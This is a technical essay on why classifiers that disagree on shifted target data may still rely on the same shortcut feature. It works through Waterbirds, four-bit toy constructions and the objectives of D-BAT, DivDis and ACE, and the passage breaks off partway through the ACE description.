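# Why predictors that disagree on target data may still rely on the same features, and how to tell the difference

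## Shortcuts, distribution shift and what it means to use a feature

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. A training procedure adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. Often several quite different rules would match those labels equally well, so two classifiers can label every training example correctly and still disagree on new pictures. Sometimes they disagree because they rely on different properties of the input, such as the animal in one case and the scenery in the other, but they can also disagree while relying on the same properties. Distinguishing these cases requires a careful account of what it means for a classifier to rely on a property.

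A standard test bed is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another, using ocean or lake for "water" and bamboo or broadleaf forest for "land". The task is to label each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background alone predicts the label 95% of the time. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. A standard network fitted the training images perfectly and reached 97.3% average test accuracy (weighted to match the skewed training proportions), but its accuracy on the worst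 of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three of the species labelled "waterbird" should be landbirds, an error large enough to distort worst-group comparisons.

The 56 waterbirds on land and the few landbirds on water are the only training evidence that the label depends on the bird and not the background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) removes that evidence in a version of the dataset called Waterbirds-CC, short for "complete correlation". Every training photograph in it shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so the bird and the background predict the label equally well.

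Source data are the labelled photographs on which researchers train a model. Target data come from the new distribution on which they compare or use the model, and usually have no labels. Here, the target data mix both kinds of bird with both backgrounds. The change from source to target is a distribution shift. A feature, or cue, is a property of the input that can help to predict the label, and a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label on source data but fails on target data. The background in Waterbirds is a shortcut because the people who set the task wanted models to classify the birds, not because of anything in the Waterbirds-CC source photographs.

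Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two, so shape, size or location alone is enough to tell them apart. A fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. Fresh images from the training distribution could not have revealed this, because location still predicts the class there. The paper also gives a less artificial example, a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

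### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which a shortcut improves accuracy on source data, so every well-trained model should learn it and show the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a model with the intended rule would score just as well as one with the shortcut, and arbitrary details of training determine which rule the model learns.

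Their simplest example is an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average duration of infection. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day when β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, and also when β is 0.4 and D is 5 days. Models that fit the early counts equally well can therefore predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

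For images, they trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of them, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On average, two of the networks gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The networks were right on only about 26% of the ObjectNet images, and with many possible labels, two networks that are both wrong about an image can still disagree, so the 51% doesn't measure how different their features are.

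A language experiment in the same paper tests the use of features more directly. The researchers trained 100 models to judge whether two sentences mean the same, again varying only the seeds. They then swapped single words to see whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". Across professions, they correlated each model's answers with the actual share of women in the job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, while scores on the ordinary test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. So the seed alone can change how strongly a model relies on a shortcut.

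Underspecification is still a problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats variation between seeds as a source of error in medical imaging, and calculates how much more evidence is needed, given that variation, to claim that one model outperforms another. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) treat complete correlation as the hard case, because the usual remedies give extra weight to labelled examples that break the correlation, and no such examples exist when the correlation is complete.

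### Simplicity bias

When several rules fit the source labels, the training procedure determines which one a network learns, and it is often the same one every time. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made pictures by placing a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, but all four standard architectures trained on the joined pictures relied exclusively on the digit. When the researchers replaced the digit with one from a randomly chosen picture, the networks' scores became unrelated to the right answer, whereas replacing the photograph in the same way left the scores essentially unchanged.

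On synthetic data, they defined a feature's simplicity exactly as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. Small networks relied on a one-piece feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored six-piece features that were always right. Averaging several independently trained networks did not fix this, since each had learned the same simplest feature. This seems to conflict slightly with the variation between seeds in the language experiment. Both results are probably right, since every run would find a cue that is far simpler than the rest, but chance would have more influence when the cues are closer in simplicity.

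Early demonstrations of simplicity bias used semi-synthetic data because, according to Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature. Their paper, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, supplies one for networks with a single hidden layer. Simplicity may not be quite the right variable, though. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from its "availability", roughly how readily a network picks it up, and finds that networks can favour a more available feature over a more predictive one. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks and conclude that a push towards wide margins between classes is not the only major cause of shortcut learning.

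Other recent work treats the bias as something designers can change. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) builds on findings that trace it to ReLU, the most common activation function, and presents learned replacements that do better on some shortcut tasks. For ordinary image classification, though, ReLU is close to optimal. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a spectral method to the digit-and-photograph task and reports that networks then generally do respond to the photograph.

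More data can also help, but only if the complex feature predicts the source labels better than the shortcut does. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once the improvement in predicting the labels outweighs the added complexity of the rule. Under complete correlation, the shortcut already predicts every source label, so no improvement is possible. On their account, then, adding more photographs of waterbirds on water would not move the network away from the shortcut.

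### Using a feature

The replacement test on digits and photographs suggests a definition. A model uses a feature if changing only that feature changes the model's output for some input. For example, if moving the gull, unaltered, from the sea to the bamboo changes the model's answer, the model uses the background. D'Amour's group calls tests of this type contrastive evaluations. They compare a model's outputs on matched versions of one input, so they can detect changes in opposite directions that could cancel out in an average over a whole dataset.

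The phrase "for some input" means that one changed answer is enough to establish use, though not how often or how strongly the feature matters. A search that finds no changed answer is evidence against use, but it is proof only if it covers every input. The edited picture need not be one that the source data could contain. Under complete correlation it never is, since the source data include no pictures of, for example, a gull in a forest. Perfect accuracy on source data therefore doesn't show which of the two features a model uses.

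A correlation between a model's output and a feature is easy to confuse with use of that feature, but either can occur without the other. On Waterbirds-CC source data, a model that responds only to birds gives answers that correlate perfectly with the background, even though it does not use the background. Conversely, suppose a stairwell lamp has two switches, one on each floor, each set by its own coin toss. The position of the lower switch has no correlation with the light, yet flipping it always changes the light. Lee and colleagues measure reliance in a toy task by the correlation between each input coordinate and the prediction, which is informative but differs from use.

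The other weaker fact is that the feature is decodable, meaning that a small, separate classifier can predict the background from the network's intermediate activations. This information may be present without affecting the network's answer.

### An example in four bits

Photographs make it hard to count possibilities, so a smaller example will carry the argument. An input consists of four bits.

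| Bit | Meaning | On source data | On target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | shape: 1 for a waterbird | equal to the label Y | fair coin |
| S | background: 1 for water | equal to the label Y | fair coin |
| D | domain flag | always 0 | always 1 |
| N | an unrelated detail, such as a speck on the lens | always 0 | fair coin |

On target data, C, S and N are independent of one another unless an example changes that. The intended label is the kind of bird, so the correct answer on target data is C. The domain flag stands for anything in the input that reveals whether it comes from source or target data, such as a new type of camera.

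Ignoring D and N, there are four combinations of C and S. The source labels determine the output for two of them, 0 when both bits are 0 and 1 when both are 1. Exactly four rules fit these labels. One follows C, one follows S, one outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, and one outputs 1 if either bit is 1. The last two rules give opposite outputs whenever C and S differ, although each uses both features.

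With all four bits there are 16 possible inputs, and the source data contain two of them. A rule can give any answer on the other 14 and still have perfect source accuracy, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different rules do. None of the eight possible target inputs occurs in the source data, because D differs, so these rules include all 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of answers on target data. The source labels don't favor any of these patterns, but simplicity bias makes some far more likely than others.

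An example is aligned if C and S point to the same label and conflicting if they point to different ones. A waterbird on land (C = 1, S = 0), for instance, is conflicting. The mix rate, a term from Daniels and colleagues, is the share of target examples that are conflicting, which is 0.5 here. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the complement, the share on which a spurious rule and the true one agree, as the "spurious ratio".

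Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information measures dependence, and agreement is only one form of dependence. It is expressed in bits and is zero only if the variables are independent. On target data, each combination of C and S has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm is log 1 and the mutual information of C and S is 0 bits. The mutual information of S with itself is 1 bit. The mutual information of S with its negation is also 1 bit, because each determines the other.

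### Why anyone wants models with different features

One reason is to find the intended rule with few labels. Suppose one model follows C and another follows S. Both are perfect on source data, but a single labelled photograph of a waterbird on land is enough to show which to keep. (If the "both" and "either" rules are also candidates, a labelled photograph of a landbird on water is needed too.) This works only if the intended rule is among the candidates because, as Benoit and colleagues point out, no later choice can make up for its absence.

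The other reason is to know when a prediction is uncertain. If the shape model and the background model agree on a photograph, their answer is correct whichever feature was meant, but someone should check the photographs on which they differ. Two models that both follow S give no such warning, because they agree on every target photograph, including the half that both get wrong. Ordinary retraining can easily produce such a pair because of simplicity bias, so researchers have built methods that train models to disagree on target data.

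## How predictors can disagree while using the same features

A model can disagree with one that follows the background by following the shape of the bird, but it can also disagree without using the bird's shape at all. In the four-bit example, many pairs of rules fit the source labels perfectly and rely on the same cue, yet give different answers on target data. The constructions below come from direct calculation on that example, or on a small variant with a continuous feature, not from published experiments. Both predictors in each pair are perfect on source data. The pairs differ in their output disagreement, the share of target examples on which the two predictors give different labels, and in the mutual information between their outputs on target data.

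### Reversing the answer on target data

The simplest way to disagree with a predictor is to reverse its answers. Suppose one predictor outputs S, answering "waterbird" whenever the background is water. A second outputs S XOR D, where XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The domain flag D is 0 on source data and 1 on target data, so the second predictor also follows the background on source data but reverses its answer on target data.

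| Data | Background S | Flag D | Output of S | Output of S XOR D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both predictors match the label in the source rows because S equals the label there, but they disagree on every target example. Their outputs still have 1 bit of mutual information, the maximum for two yes-or-no outputs.

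Both predictors use the background, and neither uses the bird's shape. With the flag D fixed, changing the background S changes both outputs at every input. If D indicates a new type of camera, the opposite predictor labels a gull on the sea a waterbird when the photograph comes from the old camera and a landbird when it comes from the new one. It gives the same two labels to a sparrow on the sea.

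Target accuracy can make the opposite predictor look better than it is. When half of the target examples are conflicting, both predictors are right half the time. If 90% were conflicting, the background predictor would be right on 10% of the target examples and the opposite predictor on 90%, even though the opposite predictor still would not use the bird.

Under the definition, these two predictors don't use exactly the same features, since only one of them uses D. But D is constant within the target data and carries no information about which birds are waterbirds, so this difference doesn't help anyone who wants a model that uses features of the bird. In the AND/OR and cut-off constructions below, the two predictors use exactly the same features.

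### Reversing the answer at random

Mutual information can show that the opposite predictor relies on the background, but a small change to the predictor can hide this reliance. The hidden-bit predictor replaces D with N, the unrelated detail that is always 0 on source data and a fair coin flip on target data. It outputs S XOR N, so it follows the background when N is 0 and reverses its answer when N is 1.

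| Data | Background S | Detail N | Output of S | Output of S XOR N | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Target | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The two predictors disagree whenever N is 1, which is on 50% of target examples. The four combinations of outputs are equally likely, as they are for C and S, so the outputs are independent and their mutual information is 0 bits. Yet changing S, with everything else fixed, changes both outputs at every input. S and N work like the two switches of the stairwell lamp. Cryptographers use the same effect to hide a message by combining it with a random key. The result depends on every bit of the message but looks like noise without the key.

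The coin doesn't have to be fair. If N is 1 on a share p of target examples, independently of S, then the disagreement is p and the mutual information is

$$I = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At p = 0.1, the predictors disagree on 10% of examples and share about 0.53 bits of information. At p = 0.5, they share 0 bits. At p = 1, they share 1 bit again but disagree on every example, because one predictor is the opposite of the other. The domain flag is therefore a hidden bit that equals 1 on all target data.

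The construction requires N to be constant on source data. If N were a fair coin there too, S XOR N would be wrong on half the source examples, and ordinary training on the labels would rule it out.

### Combining two features differently

Two predictors can also use the same features but combine them by different rules, such as the "both" rule (C AND S) and the "either" rule (C OR S).

| Shape C | Background S | C AND S | C OR S | Changing this alters AND | Changing this alters OR |
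|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither | C or S |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | C | S |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | S | C |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | C or S | neither |

Only the rows 0, 0 and 1, 1 occur in the source data, and both rules are right on them. On target data the rules disagree on every conflicting example, or 50% of the total. The outputs 0 and 0 occur together with probability 1/4, 0 and 1 with probability 1/2, and 1 and 1 with probability 1/4. AND outputs 1 a quarter of the time and OR three quarters of the time, so

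$$I = \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac{1/4}{3/16} + \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1/2}{9/16} + \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac{1/4}{3/16} \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}.$$

A predictor that follows C and one that follows S also disagree on exactly the conflicting examples. So if two models disagree only on photographs of birds on the "wrong" background, that doesn't show that one model follows the bird and the other the scenery.

The last two columns of the table show how testing models on a few edited photographs can mislead. For a waterbird on land (C = 1, S = 0), changing the background alters the answer of AND but not that of OR, while changing the bird alters the answer of OR but not that of AND. On this photograph, the two rules appear to use different features. There is no input where changing the same feature alters both answers, even though each rule uses both features somewhere.

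### Moving a threshold

The constructions so far use bits, but many features vary by degree. Let x measure how blue the background is, scaled so that x is below −1 in every source photograph of a landbird and above 1 in every source photograph of a waterbird. In target photographs, x is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1. One predictor predicts "waterbird" when x is above 0, and the other when x is above 0.5.

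| Blueness x | Data | Cut-off 0 | Cut-off 0.5 | Share of target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | source, label 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| −1 to 0 | target | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 to 0.5 | target | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 to 1 | target | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| above 1 | source, label 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The two cut-offs classify all source data correctly and disagree on 25% of target data, with a mutual information of about 0.31 bits. Any cut-offs a and b between −1 and 1 disagree on a share |a − b|/2 of the target photographs. Cut-offs at −1 and 1 disagree on all of them. Each predictor then gives the same answer for every target photograph, so its output carries no information about the other's, and the mutual information is 0 bits.

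Predictors can disagree over a threshold without a hidden bit or domain flag, because the source data don't determine how to classify intermediate values. A network can also learn a slightly different boundary more easily than an XOR, so threshold disagreement seems likely to be the most common of these constructions in practice, although this is a guess.

### Running the same training twice

The simplest way to get predictors that disagree is to train the same network twice. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, starts from random parameters and goes through the training examples in a random order, so two runs produce different networks. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained 100 copies of one architecture on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Networks that differed only in their starting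 parameters were wrong on 33.7% of test photographs on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%. When only the order of the examples differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%.

This near-equality is surprising because two networks that each get a share ε of examples wrong could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely separate mistakes and disagree on 2ε of the examples. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found that networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as they err, but one might expect networks trained on the same data to agree much more. Jiang and colleagues found that, across many settings, the error of such reruns was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement. The reruns' disagreement rate on unlabelled photographs therefore gives a rough estimate of their test error.

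Their explanation is calibration. Suppose that, for some photographs, a share q of all possible runs answers "waterbird". The collection of runs is calibrated if a fraction q of those photographs show waterbirds. Two runs picked at random disagree on such a photograph with probability 2q(1 − q), since either one may be the run that answers "waterbird". If the collection is calibrated, a single run mistakes a waterbird for a landbird with probability q(1 − q) and a landbird for a waterbird with the same probability, so its error rate is also 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.8, both rates are 32%. Averaged over all values of q, the expected disagreement equals the expected error.

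The blueness example shows how much disagreement calibration alone can cause. If the random seed places the cut-off anywhere from −1 to 1 with equal probability, two runs disagree on a third of target photographs on average, whatever the true labels are, even though every run uses only blueness.

| How the true target labels arise | Average disagreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| "Waterbird" with probability (x + 1)/2, so the runs are calibrated | 33% | 33% |
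| "Waterbird" if x is above 0 | 33% | 25% |
| From the bird's shape, unrelated to x | 33% | 50% |
| "Waterbird" if x is below 0 | 33% | 75% |

Simplicity bias can produce a worse case, in which every run in the four-bit example follows the background. Disagreement between runs is then 0%, but target error is 50%. Because the runs agree on every photograph, they would be calibrated only if they were always right.

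Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error is at most a particular measure of calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 runs that differed only in their starting parameters, the gap was 0.030 and the bound was 0.098. They note that the theorem also covers a single network that outputs probabilities. If the network is calibrated, two answers drawn at random from its probabilities differ exactly as often as a drawn answer is wrong. I think this is the clearest sign that the result is not about features, because both answers come from the same network for the same photograph.

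 This matters for what follows, because the later literature also concerns errors and not features.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular because anyone with the target labels needed to check calibration could measure the error directly. They also show that the expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the runs' own predictions, so the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration. To test calibration, they trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from another collection. Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on CIFAR-10, and was worse overall on CINIC-10. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the empirical link seems more robust than the theory offered for it.

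Under distribution shift, the evidence for the link between disagreement and error is mixed but better than the theory might suggest. Jiang and colleagues tested it on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches with the same seven classes. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement approximately matched error for all but three pairs of training and test styles (photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs). They had expected pretraining to push all runs towards the same kinds of features and so make disagreement rare. Disagreement wasn't rare, which could mean that the runs used different features or that they used the same ones differently.

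In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) looked for a weaker relationship that could hold under a shift. They tested hundreds of networks on source and target data and plotted target accuracy against source accuracy, transforming both with the inverse of the normal distribution function to straighten the curve. They plotted the agreement between pairs of networks the same way. On six of the eight shifts in their main results, both plots formed nearly straight lines with nearly the same slope and intercept. For satellite images, the slopes were 0.952 and 0.954. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the agreement line can be used to estimate the accuracy line when target labels are unavailable. On CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, for example, the agreement line predicts that a network with 95% source accuracy will reach about 88% in the fog, while the line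 fitted to the real accuracies gives about 87%.

On the other two shifts, tissue images from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new camera traps, neither plot formed a good line. On these shifts, a more refined version of the method was off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.45 points for the fog. The matching lines appeared for neural networks but not for the other kinds of model they tried, such as random forests. They also appeared for snapshots of a single network saved every few epochs (passes through the training data), so the pairs don't have to come from networks that were trained separately or designed to use different features.

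Theory explains part of this pattern. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) analysed networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the last layer. They measured disagreement as the average squared difference between two networks' outputs. Whether disagreement follows a straight line depends on which sources of randomness the networks share and how many parameters they have. Where the line exists, it has the same slope as the line for error but can have a different intercept, which would bias estimates based on disagreement. With ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the relationship is only approximately linear.

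Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, found that on corrupted CIFAR images the straight-line relationships disappear as calibration error grows. They also used measures that compare all the predicted probabilities instead of only the labels, since two networks can choose the same class with very different confidence. One such measure, the Hellinger distance, gave the best error estimates on 17 of 22 shifts where the relationship was strong. When they included the shifts where it was weak, label disagreement had the lower median error on CIFAR-10.

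A high disagreement rate between reruns is often a sign that the networks make many mistakes on target data, but it doesn't show that they have learned different cues. Random cut-offs on one feature would produce the same disagreement, and so would two sets of predictions sampled from one network.

### Different features, identical answers

Agreement doesn't show that two models share a feature either. A predictor that follows C and one that follows S disagree at a rate equal to the mix rate. If the features stay aligned on target data, the mix rate is 0 and the predictors agree on every photograph.

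| Shape C | Background S | Output of C | Output of S | Share of aligned target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Their mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for two copies of the background predictor, but C uses only the bird and S uses only the background. A researcher could see this by testing both on a single edited photograph of a gull in a forest. With a mix rate of 0.05, the two would disagree on only 5% of photographs, and a researcher might attribute that to noise.

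This case is easy to produce by accident. Anyone who compares two models on held-out Waterbirds-CC source photographs is using data with a mix rate of 0. A large, varied set of new photographs can have the same defect if the photographs vary only in other ways, such as lighting or species. The disagreement rate depends on the dataset as well as the two models, so changing the dataset can move it from 0% to 100% even if the models stay the same.

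### Why outputs alone cannot settle the matter

A method might look for different features by computing a score from two models' outputs on source and target data, such as their disagreement rate, mutual information or correlation. Two separate obstacles limit every such score, however elaborate.

A more basic obstacle is that two functions can coincide on all the available data. Suppose every target example is conflicting, so C and S are always opposites there. The background predictor S then matches C XOR D, the opposite predictor built on shape, on both datasets. On source data, D is 0 and C equals S, so both output the label. On target data, C XOR D is the reverse of C, which is S. The two functions give the same output on every example, although one uses the background and the other uses the bird's shape instead. They differ only on inputs that neither dataset contains, such as an old-camera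 photograph of a waterbird on land. A score computed from outputs on the two datasets therefore cannot be used to distinguish them. Even a full set of target labels would not help, because the two functions would be right and wrong on the same photographs.

The other obstacle arises when the functions differ on individual examples but a score depends only on how often each combination of outputs occurs. In the four-bit example, for every pair of predictors that follow different features, there is another pair that both follow the background and produce the same frequencies, so the two pairs get the same score.

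| Target data | Different features | Shared background | Disagreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix rate 0 | S and C | S and a copy of S | 0% | 1 bit |
| Mix rate 0.1 | S and C | S and S XOR N, with N = 1 on 10% of examples | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Mix rate 0.5 | S and C | S and S XOR N, with N = 1 on 50% of examples | 50% | 0 bits |
| Mix rate 1 | S and C | S and S XOR D | 100% | 1 bit |

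The match in each row is exact, and any other statistic of the joint outputs would also be equal for the two pairs.

The same construction works when a feature's two values are not equally likely. Suppose a predictor f follows the background and a predictor h follows something else. We can build a third predictor, g, that starts from f's answer and reverses it just often enough to match how often h gives each answer on target data when f gives 0 and when f gives 1. An unrelated detail of the photograph determines when to reverse, in place of a random number generator. On target data, f and g then have the same joint statistics as f and h. On source data, the detail never triggers a reversal, so g matches the labels. g still uses the background, because changing the background of a source photograph while keeping the detail fixed changes g's answer. Comparing probabilities instead of labels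 does not rule out this construction, since g can copy f's confidence as well as its answer.

We can still learn about features from outputs, because these obstacles apply to scores that use only the outputs on a fixed pair of datasets. Running the predictors on edited photographs gives outputs on new inputs. Conditions that hold other variables fixed, such as conditional independence, use information beyond the outputs. For example, S and S XOR N share 1 bit of information when N is fixed.

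One condition of the hidden-bit argument is that the models must be flexible enough to compute the reversal. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, cannot compute S XOR N from the two bits, because S would have to raise the total when N is 0 and lower it when N is 1, and a single weight cannot do both. This rules out the opposite and hidden-bit predictors for linear classifiers on these bits, but not the other constructions. AND and OR are both linear classifiers (C + S above 1.5 and above 0.5), and so are the blueness cut-offs.

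The argument also needs a usable unrelated bit. This bit must be constant or nearly constant on source data and vary in the right proportion on target data, and the network must be able to extract it from the input. For zero mutual information, it must also be independent of the background. Real photographs contain many candidates, such as compression artefacts and sensor noise patterns, but training will not necessarily find one.

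*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem for the case without such a bit. Its method, D-BAT, trains a second model to fit the source labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. The theorem assumes that the input consists of C and S alone, the first model follows C, and the unlabelled data contain only inputs where C and S conflict. The source labels fix the second model's answers on two of the four possible inputs. Disagreement fixes the other two, at 0 for a waterbird on land and 1 for a landbird on water. Only the rule S gives these four answers, so disagreement guarantees a different feature here. Adding the flag D to the input breaks the guarantee, because C XOR D meets the same requirements while ignoring the background.

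Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to produce varied features when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a different feature. They also note that networks with a large capacity can more easily disagree on the unlabelled data without changing the features they use to classify the training examples.

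## Training models to disagree, and what the training objective cannot rule out

Methods that train models to disagree add a second aim to training. Besides fitting the source labels, the models must give different answers on unlabelled target data. Three methods of this kind are D-BAT, DivDis and ACE, and all of them minimise a sum of the same form:

$$\text{source loss} + \text{weight} \times \text{target penalty}$$

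The source loss measures how badly the models fit the labels. The target penalty depends only on the models' outputs on target data, so the obstacles from the previous section apply to all three methods. But the methods use different penalties, which fail to rule out different wrong pairs of predictors.

### D-BAT: training a second model against the first

Pagliardini and colleagues train their models one after another. They train the first on the source labels in the ordinary way, then fix its parameters. Each training step for the second model uses one labelled source example and one unlabelled target example. The step moves the second model towards the label on the source example and away from the first model's answer on the target example.

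Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two models give to "waterbird" for a target photograph. The penalty is

$$A = -\log\big[\,p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\,\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that the two models' answers differ if we draw each answer at random from that model's probabilities. Suppose the first model gives 0.9 to "waterbird". If the second also gives 0.9, the chance that the answers differ is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71 (with natural logarithms). If the second gives 0.1, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. The second model minimises its source loss plus α times the penalty, where the researcher chooses the weight α. With more than two classes, the method treats every class other than one model's predicted class as a single class, so any other answer counts as disagreement.

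Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found that this was unstable and tended to produce two fairly complex rules, losing the simplest one. They want to keep the simplest rule because it may be the right one.

The method comes from a bound on error. If the intended rule fits the source labels perfectly, it is one of the rules the second model could learn, so the first model's error on target data can't exceed its disagreement with the source-fitting rule that disagrees with it most. D-BAT searches for that rule. The argument doesn't involve features. In the four-bit example, the background predictor is wrong on 50% of target examples and the opposite predictor disagrees with it on all of them, so the bound only shows that the error is at most 100%.

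### DivDis: making the answers independent

Lee and colleagues decided against rewarding disagreement directly because a model could maximise it by always predicting the opposite of another model. They call such a model an "adversary". Instead, they penalise mutual information between the models' predictions, which is as high for a model and its opposite as for two copies of one model.

Their method, DivDis, uses a single network with several output layers, called heads, on top of a shared feature extractor, and trains all the heads together. Write ŷᵢ for the answer of head i on target data. The objective is

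$$\sum_i L_{\text{source}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The last term pushes the share of target examples that a head assigns to each label toward the share p(y) that the researcher expects, which is often the share in the source data. It measures the difference with D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart.

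The blueness example shows why the method needs the last term. Heads with cut-offs at −1 and 1 share 0 bits of mutual information, but only because neither head's answer varies across the target photographs. If the researcher expects half the photographs to show waterbirds, the last term adds a penalty of 1 bit for each of these heads. Only a cut-off at 0 gives the expected proportions, and two heads with that cut-off are identical, so they share 1 bit.

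A slightly more complicated rule avoids this without a domain flag or a hidden bit. One head predicts "waterbird" when blueness is above 0. The other predicts "waterbird" when blueness is above 0.5 or between −1 and −0.5. Both fit the source labels, both label half the target photographs as waterbirds, and their predictions are independent, even though both heads use only blueness.

A head can also satisfy the training objective on the target data by being uncertain. The objective is calculated from the heads' probabilities, so a head that gives 50% to each label for every target photograph shares 0 bits of information with any other head and has the right label proportions. Daniels and colleagues criticise DivDis for having no term that favours confident answers.

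Pagliardini and colleagues go further and argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. In their comparison, each input is a point in a square, either coordinate predicts the source label, and the two coordinates conflict on every unlabelled point. They fix the first model as a horizontal boundary and look for a second among the straight lines that fit the source labels. Maximizing disagreement selects the vertical line, which uses only the other coordinate, while minimizing mutual information selects a diagonal, which uses both. Their calculation is correct but depends on the choice of unlabelled points. Lee and colleagues spread their target points over the whole square, so that the two coordinates are independent, and in that case minimizing mutual information selects the vertical line.

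### ACE: disagreeing on selected examples

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to avoid depending on one particular mix rate. The researcher supplies only a lower bound r̄ on the mix rate. Two heads learn the source labels together, and for each batch of n target examples the method does the following:

1. For every example, it computes (1 − p₁)p₂, the probability that the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1, and p₁(1 − p₂), the probability of the reverse.
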